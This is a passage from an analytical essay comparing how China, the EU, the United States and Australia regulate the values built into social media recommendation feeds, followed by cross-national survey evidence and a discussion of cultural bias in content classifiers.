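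Article 14 forbids companies from using algorithms to hide information, recommend it excessively or control hot searches in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Under Articles 11 and 14 together, a company can be required to intervene in a hot search list to promote mainstream values but forbidden to make the same intervention for its own ends.

Many of the other duties would look familiar to regulators in Brussels or Canberra. Companies may not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending (Article 8), and they must publish the basic principles of their recommendations (Article 16). They must let users refuse personal targeting or switch off algorithmic recommendation, and let them delete the tags that describe their interests (Article 17). A service that can shape public opinion or mobilize people must file its algorithm type, a self-assessment and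 other details with the regulator within ten working days of launching. The published draft also barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version dropped this.

The off switch lets users refuse personal targeting, and with it the company's guess about their interests. They have no equivalent right to reject the state's choice of values, because Article 11 covers places such as the front page, which a company can fill identically for everyone.

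The provisions set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000) for serious or uncorrected breaches of some duties, including those on addiction, filing and the off switch. These fines don't cover Articles 6 and 11, and Article 32 leaves breaches of those articles to other laws and regulations. The duty to promote mainstream values still has force, because the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, often works through campaigns, summonses and warnings. One campaign, from November 2024 to February 2025, told platforms to correct algorithms that narrowed what users saw or allowed manipulation of hot lists. In September 2025 the regulator disciplined Xiaohongshu, Weibo and Kuaishou for ranking celebrity trivia high in their hot searches. That month it also began a two-month campaign against posts that stirred up hostility or pessimism, including posts saying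 that hard work is useless. An amended Cybersecurity Law, with heavier penalties, followed in January 2026.

### Chinese defences and foreign objections

The Cyberspace Administration of China published a legal defence of the provisions, *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, in March 2022. The essay praises them for joining ethics to enforceable law. Article 4 covers broad principles such as fairness and good faith, and Article 8 applies ethics to the specific problem of addiction. The essay also argues that sorting services by risk avoids regulating them all in the same way, and that filing is a flexible tool that informs the public and encourages companies to govern themselves. These arguments are reasonable, but they concern the parts of the provisions that foreigners object to least, and the essay doesn't defend the duty to spread positive energy.

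In a 2018 commentary quoted by the South China Morning Post, the Chinese Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* argued that every line of code "indicates a judgment and carries values", so companies cannot hide behind the neutrality of technology and should use it to spread mainstream values. Bernstein and colleagues start from almost the same premise, that no feed is neutral. This premise implies that somebody chooses the values, but not that the government should.

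CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* is a translated essay by a Chinese IT professional who supports the provisions, including the duty to promote mainstream values, but doubts that they will work as written. It is hard to tell whether a company has really audited its recommendation algorithm, because the effects appear only as statistical patterns over a long period, whereas a regulator who finds an illegal post knows at once that the company's checks have failed. The essayist also had trouble finding the off switch in several major apps, despite knowing what to look for, and suggested that companies might have to ask permission before personalizing at all.

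Critics of the 2021 draft, writing in The Diplomat, accepted that it dealt with real problems, such as price discrimination and harm to minors. They expected few people to use the off switch, because users need some help handling the amount of content and many are happy with what they get. But they called the promotion of mainstream values overreach, typical of a "paternalistic and authoritarian state".

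The same Chinese authorities write the phrase "positive energy", interpret it and punish companies that get it wrong. If a user says prominently that the authorities have misjudged what Chinese people value, that criticism may itself count as negative. The difficulty of disputing the standard is a better objection than the fact that a government is promoting values. A defender could answer the second objection by pointing out that public broadcasters in democracies also promote values, and that a government that left the job to advertisers would be making a choice too.

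### The European Union: assessing risks

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, has three main rules on ranking and doesn't list opinions to promote. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It doesn't clearly require them to publish the weights as numbers. A company can describe a prediction such as "how likely you are to comment" without telling users that a comment counts as much as 30 likes.

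Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. This version need not be chronological. A feed that showed everyone the most popular posts in the country could satisfy the rule, and it would still have a strong moral standard.

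The most ambitious rule, in Articles 34 and 35, requires the same large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" of their design or use, with specific attention to recommender systems. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. These measures may include changing the ranking. Independent auditors check compliance, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

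The Act describes the risks in four groups:

| Group | What the platform must consider |
|---|---|
| Illegal content | Its spread through the service |
| Fundamental rights | Effects on, for example, dignity, privacy, free expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination and the rights of children |
| Public life | Effects on civic discourse, elections and public security |
| Health and protection | Effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence, and physical and mental well-being |

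The Act's list of systemic risks makes moral judgments, since it treats pluralism, equality and children's welfare as goods that a profitable feed must not damage. It doesn't specify how to trade them off. Suppose a classifier would reduce abuse of female politicians by 30% but also demote 5% of the legitimate criticism of them. Not using it leaves a risk to women's safety and equal part in public life, while using it creates a risk to free expression and perhaps to elections. The Act requires the company to take both risks seriously and propose an answer, which auditors and the Commission may question.

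"Civic discourse" is especially open to interpretation. Identifying a negative effect on it requires some idea of what good civic discourse is, and the theories of democracy that Helberger compares disagree about that. Someone who wants calm deliberation might see a flood of angry posts during a strike as a risk, while someone who expects politics to involve conflict might see it as healthy democracy. A company can often find a defensible reading that suits its business, which is also douek's complaint about human rights law.

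The EU's approach is still much easier to contest than China's. Platforms must publish their risk assessments and audit reports, with some redactions. Researchers can apply for data, and companies can challenge the Commission in court. The Act also lists free expression among the rights at risk, so a regulator cannot treat demotion as harmless.

### What the Commission has acted on

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's blue checkmark misled users, that its advertising archive did not meet the Act's requirements, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these findings concerned how X ranks posts. An earlier decision, in August 2024, was closer to feed design. In it, the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw a rewards scheme from the EU legally binding. The scheme gave users points for watching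 and liking videos.

The Commission has addressed ranking through investigations. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, it opened an investigation into TikTok to examine, among other things, whether the recommender system had been open to coordinated manipulation. In January 2026 it widened its case against X to cover the risks of X's recommender system, including the switch to one based on Grok. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender system. It suggested that TikTok would have to change the service's basic design.

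These cases suggest that officials prefer to act where they don't have to judge the content of lawful posts. They can show that an archive is missing or that a video plays automatically. But to show that a feed gives too much prominence to bitter but lawful arguments about immigration, they would have to decide how much prominence is appropriate. This caution is sensible, but it leaves the part of the Act on civic discourse much less developed than its text suggests.

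A private lawsuit produced one of the clearest orders about a feed. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice and to make the option easy to reach. The judges could find it inadequate that the choice reset when a user closed the app without deciding what a good feed contains.

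### The United States: protecting the platform's choice

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws against what their politicians saw as censorship of conservatives, and both states tried to set a standard for ranking posts as well as removing them. The Texas law forbade the largest platforms to "censor" posts because of their viewpoint, and its definition of censoring included "de-boosting" a post or denying it equal visibility. The Florida law restricted ranking algorithms on posts by or about political candidates and gave users a right to a chronological feed.

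NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover, such as private messages and payment services. Still, in guidance on feeds, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. She added that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance", even if it thinks the mix of private speech is unfair.

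The ruling protects a company's moral standard without approving it, so Meta may favour civility while a rival favours insult. Users' interests count for little here, because the First Amendment restricts the government and gives a user no claim against a private company. Three justices, led by Samuel Alito, did not join Kagan's opinion and thought her discussion of feeds went further than the case required.

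In a footnote, Kagan also left open the question of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without regard to "independent content standards". Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a separate opinion that an algorithm that carries out its owners' view of what is hateful may express that view. She was less sure about one that presents whatever it predicts each user will like.

How many feeds this exception could cover depends on what counts as a standard. Somebody has to set the weights in every feed, but a decision that a comment is worth 30 likes is not obviously a message, since it applies whatever the comment is about. X's main formula is closer to Barrett's doubtful case than a feed that demotes posts for cruelty is. If courts follow this distinction, a company will have more constitutional protection when it makes an explicit moral judgement about content than when it ranks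 posts to get clicks. That seems about right as a theory of expression, but it would give companies a reason to add a few content standards just to look like editors.

A company that calls itself an editor to defeat a speech law may be held liable for what its feed recommends. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, decided eight weeks after *Moody*, a federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl whose feed had shown her videos of a "blackout challenge". American law generally protects platforms from liability for what others post. The court reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression, as *Moody* suggests, TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's speech, and the protection did not cover them.

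Challenges to laws on children's feeds have most directly tested whether personalized feeds are protected speech. A California law of 2024 bars platforms from giving minors a feed based on their personal data or past behaviour unless a parent agrees. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of the law. The judges thought that whether a personalized feed is expressive depends on each platform's algorithm, so a trade association could not settle the question for all its members at once. They blocked a separate requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, which they treated as a restriction on the content of speech. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases. Under the ruling, a state may have some room to limit how a feed uses a child's data, but the court did not hold that personalized feeds are never protected.

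### Australia: a choice of default

A government can avoid ranking values, or at least appear to, by changing the default settings for users. Australia's parliament took this approach on 25 November 2026, when it passed the Digital Duty of Care Act. Under the plan announced in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalized recommendations or only the friends and creators they follow. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the aim was to give control to people, not the government.

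This is weaker, in two respects, than the move to chronological feeds by default that some coverage described, including *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026). First, the government isn't switching recommendations off for everybody. *Social media laws* (Rintoul) reported that the communications minister, Anika Wells, had ruled out requiring users to opt in to the algorithm, although *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reported that most experts would have preferred that. People who ignore the notification will presumably keep the feed they have. Second, choosing followed accounts determines who supplies the posts but not how the platform orders them, as *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (GeekRadar, 2026) points out. A company could still rank posts from a user's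 friends by predicted comments.

The vote gave the minister power to make the detailed rules rather than setting them directly, and a 12-month transition follows. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lets the minister require particular services to offer "user empowerment tools", such as control over the kind of content a service recommends. How much choice users get therefore depends heavily on what the minister specifies, as the law firm Mallesons' commentary *Digital duty of care* suggests in its section title, "My feed, my way - or the Minister's way".

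That draft also shows how hard it is to define a recommender feature. Under its wording, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information it has associated with a user's account, and display it to that user. Read literally, this covers a plain chronological feed of followed accounts, because the list of accounts a person follows is information associated with their account. Critics of recommender systems usually want that kind of feed instead. The draft also deemed all recommender features to have "negative behavioural impacts", and barred them on social media for children under 16. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, and the minister's rules may be more precise.

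The draft law names more values than Albanese's slogan implies, though it does so indirectly, by listing what a feed must keep away from people. Services would have to protect everyone from material such as threats of violence and encouragement of suicide or illicit drug use. The list for children also included material that promotes "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality". The minister could add to both lists after taking advice from the online safety regulator. Most Australians probably agree with most of what is listed, which gives it a better claim to authority than "positive energy" has. But a devout family and a feminist group might disagree about which posts are hostile to gender equality.

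The Australian duty is also narrower than the European one. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) criticized the draft for leaving out risks to democracy, elections and fundamental rights, which are central to the EU's Digital Services Act. A platform could therefore meet the Australian duty in full even if its ranking made elections more hostile.

A court can fine a company up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for breaching the duty. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election. His worry is plausible, because a company that faces a large fine for showing harmful posts, and none for burying lawful ones, has a reason to bury too much.

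### The Meta settlement

American states obtained changes to defaults by suing. On 26 August 2026 a federal judge in Oakland approved a settlement between Meta and a coalition of attorneys general. The coalition had 51 members, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The states had accused the company of knowingly designing features that drove young people to use its apps compulsively. Meta denied all wrongdoing, according to Scientific American.

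Most of the terms concern time and design. Michigan Public (2026) reported that users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and that only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts on minors' posts and accept an independent auditor with wide access to its information. According to the privacy organization EPIC, teenagers will be able to switch to a non-personalized, chronological feed, and parents will be able to make it the default. If neither changes the setting, the teenager stays on the ranked feed.

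Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years. The total rises to about $17.1 billion only if other platforms agree to similar terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). EPIC identifies those platforms as TikTok and YouTube. Meta may lose teenagers to these rivals if it alone makes its feed less absorbing, so it has an interest in their agreeing. So do the states, which would receive about $4.9 billion more. Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

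A settlement can also include requirements that a state could not impose by statute. The appeals court had found that California probably could not force platforms to hide like counts from minors, but Meta agreed to do it. A company can give up a constitutional right, and states with a strong lawsuit can pressure it to do so. Settlements get the public faster results, but lawyers negotiate the terms, including the two-hour figure, and nobody votes on them.

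DiResta and Kramer (2026) conclude in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that feeds are easier to change than Meta claimed when it warned that safer designs would break its products. The settlement supports this as a point about engineering, but it doesn't show what the changes will cost Meta, or what would happen if it made them for adults, who bring in most of the advertising money. According to Hutchinson, platforms have long said that engagement falls when people use chronological feeds.

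### Who controls TikTok's American algorithm

Congress went further with TikTok. A law of April 2024 required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the American business or see it banned. Members of Congress worried that China's government might obtain data on Americans and secretly influence what they saw. The law therefore also barred the business, once sold, from continuing to work with ByteDance to operate the recommendation algorithm.

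The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but relied on the concern about data. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that his colleagues had avoided the argument about content manipulation, writing that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'". After this ruling and *Moody*, American law protects a ranking standard from the government when an American company chooses it, but the protection is much less clear when the company answers to a foreign state. Barrett had noted in *Moody* that foreign ownership might change the analysis.

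The sale closed in January 2026, and a new joint venture now runs TikTok's American service. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture sets the content moderation rules and is responsible for retraining, testing and updating the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, inside Oracle's cloud. But Chinese officials had said in September 2025 that the deal included a licence to use ByteDance's algorithm, so American managers are operating and retraining a system whose design came from Beijing. The venture's announcement didn't include the algorithm's weights, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the old standard remained.

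Retraining on American data changes whose behaviour the model learns from, but it doesn't set the weights. A change of owner doesn't remove political suspicion either, and may only redirect it. Donald Trump's administration approved the deal, and his allies include Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison. In September 2025 Trump said he would make the feed entirely favourable to his movement if he could, then added that it would treat everyone fairly. Within days of the sale, users complained that TikTok was hiding posts critical of him, and California's governor announced an inquiry. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Users had no way to check this, which had also been the complaint about the Chinese owners.

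### One feed under many laws

Suppose a recent graduate posts a video complaining angrily that there are no jobs and that the government doesn't care. The video breaks no law in any of the places below.

| Where the viewer is | The question the law raises about ranking the video | Who answers it first |
|---|---|---|
| China | Does the video spread pessimism, or fit mainstream values well enough for a prominent place? | The company, watching the regulator |
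| European Union | Do videos like this, as the system ranks them, create a systemic risk, and would demoting them harm free expression? | The company, subject to audit |
| United States | For adults, usually none | The company |
| Australia, after the transition | Has this user chosen recommendations, or only followed accounts? | The user |

China's major platforms are largely separate from the rest of the world's, and ByteDance runs a separate app there, Douyin. Elsewhere, one system often serves all viewers. When countries' rules differ, the company running it can apply each country's rule to viewers in that country, as X does with its filter for Brazil's elections. It can instead apply the strictest rule everywhere, which is cheaper, or leave a market.

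The effects of a local ranking rule are harder to keep within one country than those of a local removal. If a platform demotes the graduate's video in Germany, fewer Germans see it, like it or share it. A model that learns from those signals may then predict less interest in Austria, although no Austrian official asked for the demotion. Courts can also deliberately give their orders effect abroad. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering Facebook to remove a defamatory post worldwide, as long as the order respects international law.

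Sometimes two governments make opposite demands. The Texas law would have forbidden a platform to demote a post because of its viewpoint, while a European risk assessment might lead the platform to do so, for example with posts that degrade women. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned large technology companies that they might break American consumer law if they censored Americans to comply with the Digital Services Act or Britain's Online Safety Act. A company that applies one cautious rule everywhere could therefore satisfy EU regulators but get into trouble with American ones.

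The United States has also used trade and immigration policy against foreign speech rules. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations that burden American companies. That July he put an extra 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing, among other reasons, Brazilian judges' demands on American platforms. After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the State Department barred five people from entering the country: Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The day before Australia's final vote, the American ambassador, David Brat, objected that the law would burden American companies more than their competitors and that "vaguely defined 'harms'" would push platforms to censor lawful speech, ABC News reported.

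This complaint is partly fair, because the harms are often vague, most of the affected platforms are American, and a rule made in Brussels can change what people in Ohio see. But the argument against foreign interference also applies to the United States. When it threatens a tariff to stop Australia from regulating feeds in Australia, it is trying to influence a standard for people who cannot vote in its elections. The threat is also hard to reconcile with the TikTok law, which rested partly on the idea that a country may refuse to let a foreign power control the algorithm its citizens use. Defenders of American policy can reply that the Supreme Court upheld that law because of data, not speech, and that a democracy's companies are less dangerous than an authoritarian state's. Australians might accept both points and still want a say in their default feed.

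Trade pressure most affects countries that sell a lot to the United States and have few large platforms of their own. The EU can resist more of it than a small state, so the rules that remain in force may reflect bargaining power as much as what citizens want.

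## What people in different countries want: survey evidence

Governments that regulate feeds tend to say the public wants regulation, while executives who resist it tend to say the public wants free speech. Researchers can check both claims with surveys, which show how much opinion differs within countries as well as between them. But researchers have mostly asked which posts platforms should remove and seldom which posts they should rank first, so the surveys are less useful for designing a feed.

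### One hateful post in ten countries

The most careful comparison comes from Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*. In late 2024 they surveyed 13,475 people online in ten democracies, with quotas for age, gender and education. Everyone read a short post that called for punishment and described its targets as "filthy animals". They adapted the post from an example of forbidden speech in X's guidelines and varied only the target, randomly assigning each respondent a version that attacked someone for their skin colour or ethnic group, their gender, or their sexual orientation. Respondents then chose what a platform should do: nothing, add a warning label, reduce how many people see the post, remove it, or suspend the account.

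Overall, 72.4% chose removal or suspension, about 21% chose a label or reduced reach, and 6.9% would have left the post alone. The rounded figures for each country are:

| Country | Do nothing | Label or reduce reach | Remove or suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4% | 14% | 82% |
| Brazil | 4% | 15% | 81% |
| South Africa | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| Germany | 6% | 20% | 73% |
| Australia | 8% | 21% | 71% |
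| United Kingdom | 8% | 21% | 71% |
| Slovakia | 7% | 24% | 69% |
| Sweden | 10% | 23% | 66% |
| Greece | 7% | 27% | 66% |
| United States | 14% | 29% | 56% |

Even in the United States, most people wanted the post removed. On average, the target's identity made little difference, with 74.2% wanting removal or suspension when the post attacked someone's ethnicity, 71.9% for sexual orientation and 69.2% for gender. But Sweden and South Africa showed opposite patterns. Swedes were least likely to want removal or suspension when the post attacked gender (60%) and most likely when it attacked sexual orientation (72%), while South Africans were most likely to want it for gender (84%) and least likely for sexual orientation (76%).

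Before showing the post, the team asked respondents to weigh freedom of speech against the harm it might cause, on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer free speech) to 100 (strongly prefer protection from harm). In all ten countries, people with higher scores were more likely to want removal or suspension. The gap between people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of their country's scores was 11 percentage points in Slovakia and about 30 in Sweden and the United States. Americans at those two percentiles therefore differ at least as much as France and the United States do, since the two national figures are 26 points apart. Left-right politics was a less consistent predictor. It made a difference of 24 points in the United Kingdom, but the team detected no difference in South Africa or Slovakia.

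Part of this result follows from the questions themselves, since somebody who puts protection from harm above free speech has nearly answered the question about the post already. The scale also does not explain the differences between countries. In *What People Want from Platforms Isn’t What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling* (2025), the same team reports that Swedes leaned furthest towards free speech, with a mean of 37.4, compared with 42.4 for Americans. Yet more Swedes than Americans wanted the post removed. Some other factor separates the two countries, perhaps how much people trust whoever removes posts.

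The post was also an easy case, because the team deliberately chose an extreme one so that people in every country would understand it without local knowledge. Agreement about it is weak evidence of agreement about the cartoon of a religious figure, where people dispute whether the post is an attack at all. On a somewhat broader question, TUM's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025) reports that only 17% of the same respondents would let users post offensive content to criticize particular groups, ranging from 9% in Brazil to 29% in the United States.

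### Beyond Europe and the Americas

None of those ten countries is in Asia, and only one is in Africa. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank that campaigns for free expression, commissioned surveys in 33 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Jordan. Its index averages eight questions about censorship and controversial speech. Support ranged from 54% to 88%. It was highest in the Scandinavian countries, Hungary and Venezuela, and generally lowest in Muslim-majority countries and the Global South.

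A single score like this is not much use for choosing a standard, because people's support for free speech depends on what is being said. In most of the countries, large majorities backed free speech in the abstract, but fewer would allow statements that offend minorities or the respondent's own religion, support homosexual relationships, or insult the national flag. Women were less willing than men to allow the offensive statements but more willing to allow the ones supporting homosexual relationships. Whether women score higher or lower than men therefore depends on how many questions of each sort the think tank included.

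Opinion also changes over time. Between 2021 and 2024, support fell most in Japan, Israel and the United States, and rose most in Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan, though these three still ranked low. In a 35-country survey by Pew Research Center (2025), a median of 59% called it very important that people can speak without state censorship. But Pew also found that the share of Americans who called a free press very important rose from 67% in 2015 to 80% in 2019, then fell back to 67% in 2025. A platform that had set its American standard from the 2019 figure would have relied on a temporary rise.

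African surveys show a similar ambivalence. Across 38 countries, 65% of people support the media's right to publish without government control, according to Afrobarometer's *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa* (2026). But in an earlier Afrobarometer round covering 18 countries, majorities thought digital media helped spread false information and hate speech, and government limits on undesirable messages were generally popular. People can hold both views without contradiction, since they may want newspapers to be free to expose a minister and also want the government to limit rumours about a neighbouring ethnic group.

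In 25 of the 38 countries, fewer than half of citizens feel completely free to say what they think. Some of the others will presumably be careful with an interviewer who asks about censorship. The Future of Free Speech found that support for free speech was generally higher where people had more of it. This caution could explain part of the pattern. People may also get used to the rules they live under, or governments may follow public opinion. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. China, where the government claims to know which values are mainstream, is not among the 33 countries.

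### Who should set the rules

In *What Do People Want?*, a study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, Ejaz, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 2,000 people in each of eight countries who should have greater responsibility for deciding what content social media platforms allow. On average, 61% chose the platforms and 28% the national government. The platforms came first in every country, though in the United Kingdom only by 51% to 40%. Left-leaning Britons were the main exception, with 44% choosing the platforms, compared with 57% of right-leaning Britons. In Japan, left- and right-leaning respondents gave almost identical answers.

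This gives Zuckerberg and Musk only a weak mandate, because respondents may have taken "responsibility" to mean either the power to write the rules or the duty to fix problems. Majorities, from 64% in Germany to 77% in South Korea, also said that social media platforms should be held responsible for showing false information that users post. A court or a regulator would usually have to enforce that. Many respondents doubted the companies' fairness too. Among Americans on the right, 69% thought social media was systematically biased towards certain political views, as did 71% of Argentines on the left.

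Survey results also depend on which answers are offered. In the ten-country survey, Theocharis and his team asked who should mainly be responsible for creating a safe environment on social media, and offered individual citizens as one of the answers. According to the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*, 35% chose platform operators, 31% citizens and 30% governments. The share choosing platforms ranged only from 29% to 39% across countries, but support for governments and citizens varied widely. In Germany and France, 37% chose governments, compared with 14% in Slovakia. In Sweden, 39% chose citizens, compared with 17% in Germany.

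Both surveys included Germans. When the only alternative was the government, 52% chose the platforms, compared with 39% in the survey that also offered citizens. The two questions differ in other ways, so the third option may not explain the whole drop, but a company that cites the first figure as public consent should mention the second. Neither survey offered an independent board or a citizens' assembly. People who chose "individual citizens" may have meant that users should behave better, not that they should vote on the rules.

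### What people want a feed to promote

A few researchers have asked people directly which content should be prominent. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje and colleagues asked 511 Americans which kinds of content spread widely and which should. Respondents thought that divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't, and that accurate, nuanced and educational content should go viral but usually didn't. These views were only weakly related to people's politics or how much they used social media.

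That is a surprising amount of agreement for a country so divided about platforms, and it is evidence against the view that clicks already reveal what people want. But "accurate" and "nuanced" are terms of praise, so people can agree that accurate posts about immigration should spread while disagreeing about whether any given post is accurate. Respondents may also have described the tastes they would like to have. The study supports giving outrage less weight more strongly than it supports any particular definition of quality, and it covers only one country.

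In one question, Theocharis and colleagues asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0, for feeds that moderation has made completely free of misinformation, to 10, for feeds where users can post anything without restrictions. Most people leaned towards 0, although the United States had a larger group at the unrestricted end. In Brazil and South Africa, average support for protection was fairly strong, but a notable minority wanted no moderation at all, so a feed set to the national average would be far more moderated than that minority wants. Respondents also did not have to say how many true posts they would accept losing by mistake, although a real system that removes more falsehoods will remove more true posts too.

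People also judge their own experience of social media separately from its effect on their country. Ejaz and colleagues subtracted the share of people who saw a negative effect from the share who saw a positive one.

| Country | Net effect on you personally | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | +44 | +26 |
| United States | +18 | −8 |
| United Kingdom | +16 | −12 |
| South Korea | +8 | −7 |
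| Germany | −5 | −27 |

In three of these countries, people on balance thought social media was good for them personally but bad for people in general. A company that asks users only whether they like their own feeds will miss this concern about the effect on everyone.

The surveys don't contain the information needed to turn any of these answers into a ranking. Reducing the hateful post's reach was one of the five options in the ten-country experiment, but Theocharis and colleagues combined it with warning labels in their results. Even with a separate figure for downranking, an engineer would not know whether to halve a post's score or divide it by ten, or what to do when the classifier gives a post a 40% chance of being hateful. People would have to compare outcomes, such as a feed with fewer insults but more mistakes against one with more insults but fewer mistakes.

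### Schwartz's circle of values

Another approach is to ask people what matters to them and build the feed from that. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users weight 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as broad goals that guide people's choices and that each person ranks differently. His 1992 version had ten values, which he and his colleagues divided into these 19 in 2012.

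| Part of the circle | Values | Opposite part |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, pleasure | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, wealth, protecting one's public image | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Personal security, security of society, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility | Openness to change |
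| Self-transcendence | Caring for people close to one, being dependable, equality and justice, protecting nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

(Pleasure, public image and humility sit on the borders between parts.)

The values form a circle because pursuing one goal helps with some others and gets in the way of the rest. Someone who tries to keep up family traditions will usually find it easy to obey rules and harder to seek constant novelty. To test this, researchers describe people with different goals and ask respondents how much they resemble each person described. The researchers correlate the answers and plot each value as a point, placing two values close together if the same people tend to favour both. If the theory is right, the points should fall in roughly the predicted order around a circle, with tradition far from stimulation.

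They have done so, approximately, in samples from dozens of countries. The order of importance varies more between countries, but caring for close others tends to come near the top and power near the bottom. Ronald Fischer and Schwartz found in 2011 that most values varied much more among people in the same country than between countries. This matches the survey about the hateful post, and it counts against giving every user in Nigeria or Norway the national average as a default.

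Critics point out that many early samples consisted of students and schoolteachers, and that the theory's circle of values fit poorly in some samples from sub-Saharan Africa, India and Malaysia. Schwartz and his colleagues suspected that the problem was the original questionnaire, which asked people to rate abstract words. In 2001 they got better results in South Africa and Uganda by using short descriptions of people instead. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that how well the theory fits depends partly on how people are asked about their values.

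Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz reported in 2008 that researchers could use a shorter version of the questionnaire, given in 20 countries, to study how values related to other attitudes, but not to compare average scores across all 20. As with ratings of posts, the same answer may not mean the same thing in two countries. A questionnaire about 19 values also can't detect a value it leaves out, even one that matters a great deal in places its designers didn't study.

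The largest problem with using the circle of values for ranking is that it describes people's motives, which don't correspond to particular kinds of post. A video of a religious festival can be both traditional and exciting, and someone who cares about security may want fewer crime stories or more of them.

### Whose judgement a classifier carries

The values people report in surveys affect a feed only if a classifier can recognize them in posts, and someone has to supply the examples of insult or caring that the classifier learns from. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), Lee, Jung and colleagues had people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, South Africa and Singapore label the same English posts as hateful or not. The labels from all five countries agreed on only about 56% of the posts.

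A language model used to rate posts brings in its own judgements. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues asked one of Anthropic's models questions from international opinion surveys. Its default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling the model to answer as someone from another country shifted its answers, sometimes towards a stereotype. Translating the questions did not reliably bring its answers closer to the views of people who speak the language. Newer models may do better, though these results don't show by how much, but a company that asks a model to rate posts for "respect" still has to check whose idea of respect the model applies.

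Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 specialists who work on detecting harmful content, mostly in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. One Swahili researcher said that Americans call a friend "dawg", but the word is disrespectful in Kenya. Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, had missed such cases "by applying American scale".

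A platform can apply the same value with the same weight in two countries and still rank a post differently. Suppose a post with many comments calls someone "dawg" and gets 3.2 points from engagement, and the platform gives insult a weight of −3. If the classifier was trained on Americans' judgments and rates the insult at 0.1, the post scores 2.9. If it was trained on Kenyans' judgments and rates the insult at 0.8, the post scores 0.8 and falls below the neighbour's appeal for help, which scores 0.9.

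Some failures come from tools designed around English. Tamil builds long words from a root and many endings, and these tools cut them in the wrong places. One reduced a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to a word for sprout, so the classifier missed it. Other failures come from a lack of money or local knowledge. A company assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand. A team working on Tamil needed help from feminist activists and survivors of harassment to recognize that "shuttlecock" was an insult aimed at Muslim women who wear the burka. Quechua specialists complained that companies relied on old Bible translations.

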